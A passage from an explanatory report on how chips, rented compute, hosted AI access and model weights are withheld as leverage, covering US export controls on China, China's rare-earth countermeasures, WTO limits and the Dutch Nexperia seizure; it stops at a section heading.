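# Withholding chips, compute and model weights as a lever in AI disputes and crises

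## What it means to withhold chips, compute or model weights

In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop every foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

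To withhold a good is to refuse, delay, limit or take away a supply that someone else wants or relies on. Withholding a supply that has already begun is called a cut-off. The supplier is whoever controls the good, either a company or a government acting through one, and the target is whoever goes without. In the AI industry, the goods are chips (the processors that train and run models), compute (the working capacity of those chips, owned or rented) and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. Withholding can also fall outside that definition, since one company can withhold a good from another over a contract, and a supplier may withhold a good without trying to influence anyone.

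### From chip to hosted access

AI models reach their users through a long, mostly physical supply chain. A company such as Nvidia designs a chip using specialised software, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) found that one foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and that it relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

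A government can step in at any of these points. The options listed in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) are to restrict exports of processors, manufacturing equipment, design software or specialised materials, to control access to cloud computing, or to sanction firms and their customers. A country that loses access to manufacturing equipment can keep running its existing factories but misses the next generation, while one that loses access to chips keeps its data centres but cannot enlarge them. A manufacturer can suffer much sooner, because it cannot quickly test and approve a new supplier. The paper rightly warns against talk of "supremacy". Suppliers at one stage depend on others elsewhere in the chain, as Taiwan's foundries depend on foreign equipment, software, materials and customers, so somebody can usually retaliate.

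A data centre houses thousands of finished chips, along with networking and cooling equipment, and draws a great deal of electricity. The owner uses the chips or rents them out. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting it from the network or the power. Someone who rents compute therefore depends on the owner's continuing consent, unlike someone who has already bought chips.

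Training a model on this hardware produces its weights, a file that anyone with enough compute can use to run the model. The developer may keep the file private or publish it, which makes the model "open-weight". A government can forbid developers to send the file abroad, as the Biden administration did in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect.

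Most customers never handle the weights and have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the network and get answers back while the developer or a cloud company keeps the file. At this last stage, a supplier can cut off one account, one country or the whole service within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the June letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and announces the removal of access on the same date. Buying from a local company does not remove the risk, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software, models, updates or support (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*).

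### Pressure, denial and precaution

Arguments over whether a cut-off "worked" become confused when people assume different purposes. Three purposes are easiest to distinguish by asking what would restore the supply.

If the purpose is pressure, the supplier restores supply when the target concedes. The supplier must make a demand that the target can meet, and the target must believe that meeting it will restore supply. If the purpose is denial, no concession will help, because the supplier wants the target to go without the capability permanently. Success then depends on what the target still cannot do years later. If the purpose is precaution, the supplier holds back something thought to be unsafe until somebody has repaired the fault or improved the safeguards. The target need not have done anything to cause the cutoff or to end it.

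Chavez separates restrictions on a party from restrictions on a capability, which gives a clue to an order's purpose. An order that names a company or country looks like pressure or denial, while one that withdraws a whole model from everyone in a broad class looks more like precaution. But an order can have more than one purpose, as the June order may have had. Officials acted after a report that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, which is a reason for precaution. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also describes later reporting, from a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had reached Mythos and that an adversary might distil it (train another model on its outputs), which would be a reason for denial. Better safeguards against misuse would address the first worry but might do very little about the second. Stimson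 Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the possibility that governments can also use measures against AI risk as political leverage over the industry, which would make pressure another purpose of the same order.

A rival supplier undermines all of these purposes. A target with an alternative has no need to concede to pressure, and it can acquire elsewhere a capability it has been denied. A precaution also achieves little if the same danger is available from another supplier. Anthropic made this point as part of its complaint, claiming that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. The company is an interested party, but its reasoning holds if the claim is true.

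### Rival and excludable goods

How easily a supplier can withhold something depends on what it is. Economists classify goods by how rival and how excludable they are. A good is rival if one person's use takes it away from others, as with a sandwich but not a song. It is excludable if whoever controls it can keep others from using it. Chips, rented compute, hosted access and published weights differ considerably on these two scales.

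| Good | Rival? | Excludable? | What the target keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, until delivery | The chips it already has |
| Rented compute | Yes | Yes, at any time | Whatever data and weights it stored elsewhere |
| Hosted access | Partly | Yes, at any time | Past answers |
| Published weights | No | Hardly, after the first download | The whole model |

A chip's buyer gains the power to exclude others from using it, while the owner of rented compute keeps that power. Both are rival, as Sastry and colleagues explain, because hardware has finite throughput and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment.

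Hosted access is hard to classify as rival or non-rival. The model weights are non-rival, since a developer can copy them to a second data centre and still have the original. But the model occupies chips while it produces each answer, so an additional customer leaves less for the others only when there are no spare chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of compute as high and that of a trained model as medium. The medium rating seems to average two very different cases. A closed model on a well-guarded server is highly excludable unless it is stolen, while a published model is hardly excludable because its developer cannot recall the copies, even if it deletes the file from its own site.

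Yet published weights are of no use to someone who cannot run them. Sastry and colleagues (2024) estimate that running a single copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and that running a service in high demand takes thousands. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the vast majority of nations and organisations can neither train nor host such models. It reports a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A ministry in the Compute Desert may have a copy of the weights, but it still has to rent compute from a supplier that can refuse.

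### Why a central position gives power

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the best-known account of why some states can cut others off. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, so a few hubs eventually carry most of the traffic. Firms build these hubs to save money, not to give states power, but every hub is on some state's territory. That state can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

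Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A small group of European and American banks set it up in 1973 to replace telegrams and telex. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it was in serious trouble.

To use such a position, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and states that share hubs have to act together. It also needs domestic laws and agencies that can order the hub's operator to do what it wants. Farrell and Newman judged, for example, that the United States had the institutions to extract information from the big internet companies, which gave it the panopticon effect, but not the institutions to demand that those companies cut another state off.

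Woodward and Rogoyski think AI meets these conditions. They see the hub as a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, and two countries, the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. In their account, hosted models came to meet the institutional condition when the June order stretched American doctrine, which had not generally treated foreign remote use of American software services as an export.

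Farrell and Newman's argument fits lithography machines closely, since they have one maker, but it fits models less well. A bank cannot leave SWIFT on its own, because SWIFT's value comes from the other banks that use it, whereas a software firm can switch to another developer's model without waiting for anyone, provided that a model nearly as good exists. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, and parts of the market for AI models may be becoming like that. How well the argument fits chips is also open to doubt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

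### How hard the good is to replace

All this rests on an older and simpler idea. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how a country could turn trade into dominance. Any sovereign state can interrupt its own exports and imports, but doing so gives it little power over a partner who can quickly buy the same thing elsewhere, and much more over one who can't. Leverage should therefore be measured by how hard it is for the target to replace what it loses, and the supplier's size is a poor guide to that.

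The economists Liu and Yang have since tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The finding concerns the threat of trade disruption in general, so it doesn't show how strong the American hold is over one narrow good, such as advanced chips, and that hold could still be strong.

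A cut-off also gives the target a reason to start finding replacements, though this takes time. Sastry and colleagues, quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expect a target to turn first to smuggled chips, chips outside the controls and rented cloud compute, and later to make do with larger numbers of weaker chips. Sometimes the possibility of a cut-off is enough to start the search. The United States long degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and after ending that practice in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe, although a US ally, went on to fund Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, for tens of billions of dollars in all.

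### Who can order supply

A target that cannot replace the good or persuade the supplier can still look for a central authority, meaning a government or court that can make both sides obey. Such an authority can order the supplier to provide the good, seize control or forbid the cut-off.

Within a single legal order, there is usually an authority that can require a dominant supplier to grant access. SWIFT refused to admit La Poste, the French postal company, on the grounds that it was not a traditional bank. Farrell and Newman relate that in 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT had a monopolistic position in its market and had to open its network. The regulator's authority was enough, even though La Poste had no leverage of its own over SWIFT.

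No international body can reliably guarantee a state's access to AI. A Just Security article proposes formal agreements among like-minded states that would provide this guarantee, but says they "do not yet exist." The model is the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supply fails. Private promises are a weak substitute because, as Chavez notes, a sanctions order overrides any contract to the contrary. A cloud company can therefore keep its pledge to serve a foreign customer only until its government forbids it. In his view, only the US government can limit its own power to cut allies off, and so far it has done little to do so. Its promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates, which American officials have called "ironclad", is not a law.

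This leaves a foreign target in a weak position, because the only authority that could order the supplier to resume is often the one that ordered it to stop. When a company acts at its own discretion, as SpaceX did in limiting Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service, the company's government might in principle step in, but the target has to ask for this as a favour.

### Four questions

The same four questions apply to every case of withholding.

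1. Who controls the supply? It may be a company, a government that can give the company orders, or a different party at each stage of the chain.
2. What does the target lose, and how soon? Hosted access can vanish in an afternoon, while a ban on new chips leaves the old ones running.
3. What does the cut-off cost the supplier? Lost sales are the visible part. Other customers, who were never the target, may also start looking for a supplier they trust more.
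4. Who can overrule it? If a court or ministry stands above both parties, the cut-off may last only until that body rules. If none does, it lasts until the supplier relents or the target finds another source.

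## United States limits on AI chip sales to China

Nvidia designs the AI chips that Chinese companies most want, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has decided whether Chinese buyers may have them. The bureau runs export controls, which are laws against sending certain goods to certain places or people without a licence. Beijing later also restricted what its own companies could import. In December 2026 Washington still permitted sales of one fairly powerful chip, the H200, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it.

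### How the controls work

The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since late 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A weaker chip can also need a licence if it has high performance for its area, because buyers could otherwise get round the limit by wiring many small chips together.

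The first version of the rules, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. To stay under the limit, Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the government kept the licence requirements and closed such loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is only about 2,400, but its memory is fast enough to make it good at running trained models.

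Exporters can apply for a licence to sell a chip above the threshold, and the result depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau refuses unless there is a special reason to approve, while under "case-by-case" review it may well approve. The government can therefore loosen or tighten the controls a great deal without changing the thresholds. It also keeps an Entity List of named firms, whose suppliers need licences that the bureau usually refuses.

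The United States relies on the foreign direct product rule to control sales that its other export rules would not obviously cover, such as those by a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer. Under this rule, a good made abroad falls under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced foundries use American machines to etch, coat and inspect their wafers, so the rule covers nearly all their most advanced chips, even when both the customer and the design are Chinese. The United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2020 and added one for advanced AI chips in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024)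 added more in December 2024. A foundry that defied the rule would risk losing the American machines, spare parts and software it needs to operate.

### The H20 and the rare earths

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had developed the chip specifically to comply with US export rules (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). The company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments that quarter. Chinese companies kept the H20s they already had but could no longer expect to get more.

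A few days earlier, China had responded to President Trump's new tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, metals used in the powerful magnets in cars, weapons and factory equipment. It had also retaliated over chips in December 2024, when it banned shipments of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States after the Biden administration widened its chip restrictions. China's position in some of these goods is even stronger than the American position in chips. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

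Magnets ran short within weeks, and some carmakers halted production. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised licences for the H20 after all, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had put the chip into its deal with China over magnets. So a chip control became part of a bargain, but the United States gave it up to regain access to magnets that China was withholding.

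In October 2025, Beijing extended its controls to more rare earths, certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. This "dramatically" widened their scope, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Under Beijing's own version of the foreign direct product rule, some goods made outside China would also have needed licences if they contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

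Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls for a year and also suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The United States reduced some tariffs and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. It also suspended a month-old rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The AI chip thresholds and China's April licensing requirements for the seven elements did not change. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, says in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still prohibits mineral exports to American military users.

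In November 2026 China extended the pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027, when the truce expires, and the pause on the minerals ban to 27 January. Short extensions like these preserve the threat and do China little harm. The Business Times reports that China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, and the H20 reversal supports this. The United States was under much more pressure to settle quickly, because a car factory without magnets stops in weeks, while an AI company without new chips keeps using its old ones and falls behind over years.

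### The H200, permitted but not delivered

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. But the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the administration never agreed to let Nvidia sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

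The terms followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the bureau moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Several conditions applied:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States.
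- The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American users.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone to whom it gave remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of the chips before export.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States. Exports from other countries remained under a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States to qualify. The US government charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chip arrived. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but routing chips through the country made the charge a tax on imports.

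By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved around 10 Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026).

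Beijing caused most of the gap. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. They resisted the H200 in early 2026 and later let a small number of technology companies buy limited quantities. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported these deliveries in August and said that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

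China has turned away American chips despite being short of them because its government wants a domestic chip industry, which needs customers. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, want the best hardware they can get this year. The government also has reason to fear depending on a supply that the United States has already cut off once. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it more reason in July 2025, when he said openly that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

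Sales eventually picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. However, Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* repeats Reuters figures, from unnamed sources, that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is $4,000 a chip, and an H200 costs tens of thousands. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales or the estimate is too high.

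On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). One plausible explanation is that China had largely refused to accept deliveries even before the halt, as Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise says, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Another is that Nvidia was under growing political scrutiny in the United States. American policy had not changed. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected H200 sales to remain lawful, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

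Selling an H200 to China therefore required a US licence, Chinese permission to import the chip, and a company's decision that the sale was worth the trouble. Neither government nor the company could force the others to agree.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in Malaysia. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. The rules of October 2023 barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly state whether renting out the chips counted. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a National Law Review blog post that recounts this history, concludes that the rental trade at least appeared lawful. Leading Chinese AI laboratories used rentals to get access to Nvidia's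 Grace Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*.

A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same limit applies to Macau and to the other countries under an American arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the total can come from one data centre or from several "linked" ones that share work, and access through an intermediary counts too. Chip exporters have to check who their customers' customers are. The rule also applies after delivery, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a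 Chinese company above the limit needs permission for the change of use.

Twelve million TPP is the maximum power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model, but it is enough to run many copies of one if each copy takes a few dozen chips, as Sastry and colleagues estimate. On its face, the rule also lets a Chinese company rent smaller amounts in several unconnected data centres. The rule therefore limits training much more tightly than use. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and videos for users.

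The rule also affects countries it does not target. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, and warns that chip designers based in some friendly countries, including Israel, face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes tighter duties on foundries, which have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is harmless. The rule also formally removed the Biden-era control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

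The legal basis for restricting the rental of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies is doubtful. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no chip, software or technology. The bureau had even supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate such services. It now says that its October 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. A data-centre operator that relied on the old advice would have a reasonable argument in court. But the bureau has some protection, because the export control statute exempts its rules from advance public comment and from the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions.

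The government was divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Bessent had publicly complained about the "leakage" of American chips to China and blamed Commerce for moving slowly.

Investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could take $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year. Kress replied that it would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. The two claims are compatible because Nvidia can replace the barred sales at little cost as long as it can sell every chip it makes. The rule would cost it more later if demand fell or if customers in Southeast Asia had found other suppliers by then.

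Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. A week later Beijing nonetheless extended its pause on the minerals ban, apparently to keep its strongest reply in reserve.

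In early December 2026, most of this was unsettled. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had until mid-February, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain licences. Public comments on the rule were due by 19 January, nine days after the truce was to expire. Congress was considering the Match Act, a bill to make allies such as Japan and the Netherlands follow American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he testified to two House committees for nearly 12 hours. Lawmakers questioned him about a $25 million donation that Nvidia had reportedly made towards Trump's White House ballroom, and according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he said the White House had asked for it. Democrats,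 who were to take control of Congress in January, planned further hearings.

### Leverage or only denial

Nobody in Washington has named a concession that would end the chip controls. The United States attached no demand to the October 2022 rules, and in September 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his side had taken export controls with a national security purpose "off the table" in trade talks. A control that the supplier refuses to discuss cannot put much pressure on the target to concede anything, and its purpose is to deny the target the chips.

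If anything, China has tried to use the controls as leverage. At talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to easing the controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited by The Korea Times. In 2025 Washington eased the H20 ban in a bargain over magnets. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects Beijing to answer any new American controls with wider ones on rare earths. The H200 decision might count as an American attempt to gain influence by supplying chips, as Lutnick described, but it failed because Beijing declined to become dependent on American chips.

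Denial is harder to judge. Critics of the controls most often cite the growth of Chinese chipmakers. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, projects that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers falls from 34 to 21 per cent. Huang has described a steeper fall. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) sets his testimony beside his complaint that the controls took Nvidia from 95 per cent of the Chinese market to nothing. Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market, with revenue to improve its chips and programmers who had to learn its software, while the United States lost both the sales and China's dependence on American chips.

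This is a serious argument, but the market shares don't establish it. When chips are scarce, a large share of the market can still be a small number of chips. TrendForce's figures also cover only the market inside China, so they leave out the American chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. And Beijing's own import limits caused some of the fall in foreign sales. China had been trying to build a domestic chip industry since well before 2022 and would probably have favoured Huawei at some point whatever Washington did, though the controls may have hastened this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the controls may have surprised Beijing in 2022 and that China has since made real progress on a domestic supply chain.

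Estimates of chip output make the controls look more effective. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending his own policy, and Huawei has expanded since. Still, if he was roughly right, two Chinese companies buying their full allowances of 100,000 H200s each could have acquired as many chips as Huawei made in 2025, and Commerce approved about 10 companies. Each H200 was also more capable than Huawei's best chip of that year. Sales on that scale would have undone much of the controls' effect if Beijing had let the chips in.

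The Jefferies forecast suggests how much Chinese companies have relied on chips abroad. Licensed Hopper sales to China of $2.4 billion a quarter come to less than $10 billion a year, while the bank thinks the remote-access rule could cost Nvidia at least four times that. The comparison is rough, since the forecast presumably includes some business with customers unconnected to China. Still, the best evidence that the controls hurt is the trouble Chinese companies have taken to get round them, since companies with enough good chips at home would have little reason to rent so many in Malaysia.

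There is also evidence that chips reached China despite the controls. Smuggling is hard to measure, and Huang's testimony on 1 December did little to clarify its extent. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. The Republican majority's milder summary was that Huang had referred to reports of smuggling and had not disputed them, as Hardwareluxx's *Jensen Huang vor dem US-Kongress* reports. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of diverting chips. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, its Malaysian subsidiary and a unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba on the Entity List. Huang resigned after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom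 US officials suspect of contact with a Chinese spy agency. He says he knew of no espionage or smuggling and did not believe at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Enforcement seems to have been weak even for lawful sales. Meeks said that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, knew of no checks on the H200s after they reached China. The January rule required Chinese buyers to screen their users, but if Meeks's account is right, the United States largely had to trust them to do so.

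Supporters conclude that the controls need better enforcement. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, calls remote access a loophole that China had exploited "for years". The strongest version of the supporters' case holds even if some chips get through and China keeps advancing. Smuggled chips cost more and come without reliable support, and access to rented ones can end when a rule changes. If AI advances quickly, a delay of two or three years at the right moment could matter a great deal, even if Huawei eventually catches up.

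Critics can accept all this and still reply that a delay is valuable only if the United States uses it well. They can add that Washington has spent four years alternately tightening and relaxing the rules, giving China a strong reason to develop its own chips and then offering to sell it better ones. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have limited how much computing power Chinese companies can get and raised its price, but have won no lasting concession from Beijing. Whether the delay will outlast the Chinese effort to replace American chips depends largely on how many good chips Chinese foundries can make, and market share is a poor measure of that.

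### Why the World Trade Organization has not intervened

China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, two months after the first rules. Its complaint was good on its face, because Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally forbids members to restrict exports through bans, quotas or licences.

The American defence rests on Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military and an "emergency in international relations". The United States reads "it considers" to mean that each member judges for itself and that no WTO panel may second-guess it.

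WTO panels have rejected that reading. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. In December 2022 other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium and American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The United States had defended both on security grounds. It would find limits on advanced chips with military uses easier to defend than steel tariffs, so China might well lose, but China could expect a panel to examine the American claim.

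A WTO panel ruling would probably have no effect. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. Because the United States has blocked new appointments, the body has been unable to take new appeals since December 2019, and its last member left in 2020. A panel's ruling isn't binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can avoid the ruling by appealing. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings. China has requested consultations over the chip limits, the talks that must come before a panel, but there has been no ruling on its complaint.

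Even if China won at the WTO and the ruling stood, the WTO could not make the United States issue an export licence. It could only authorise China to retaliate with trade barriers of its own, which China has been doing since 2024 without authorisation.

WTO dispute settlement used to work better. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against China's export quotas and duties on rare earths, and China dropped the quotas the following year. The WTO's Appellate Body still functioned then, and China had defended its quotas as a conservation measure. In 2025 China justified its new rare earth controls on national security grounds. The security exception that protects American chip controls may now protect China's mineral controls too, so neither government has much to gain from a narrow ruling on it.

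## The Dutch takeover of Nexperia and China's export block

Nexperia is a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips. According to IO+'s *Dutch cabinet seizes Nexperia over technological security fears*, it ships more than 110 billion products a year for revenue of $2.06 billion, or about two cents each. In autumn 2025, the Netherlands used an emergency supply law against Nexperia, and China responded by stopping exports from the company's Chinese plant. The case is relevant to AI because makers of AI chips also spread their production over several countries, so a government that seized one of them could face a similar export block.

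### One production line in two jurisdictions

Nexperia was part of the Dutch chip company NXP until 2017, when NXP sold it to Chinese investors. Wingtech, a technology company listed in Shanghai, acquired a majority stake in December 2019, according to a timeline that the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, sent to parliament (*Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, 2025). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. The head office stayed in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands.

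Nexperia makes its chips in two stages. Factories in Germany and the United Kingdom produce most of its wafers, which are thin discs of silicon that each carry many unfinished chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into individual chips, then package and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of the Chinese unit in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

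European wafer production and Chinese packaging are of no use without each other. Karremans made this point in his letter to parliament of 19 November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), and argued that this mutual dependence made Europe safer. As long as China needed European wafers and Europe needed Chinese packaging, each had a reason to keep supplying the other.

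European governments had been uneasy about Nexperia's ownership for years. Britain forced the company to sell a wafer factory in Newport, Wales, and Germany excluded it from subsidies. In late 2023 Nexperia approached the Dutch ministry to discuss how to ease these concerns. American policy then made the matter more urgent. Wingtech had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, and the half-ownership rule that Washington published on 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

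### What the Goods Availability Act lets a minister order

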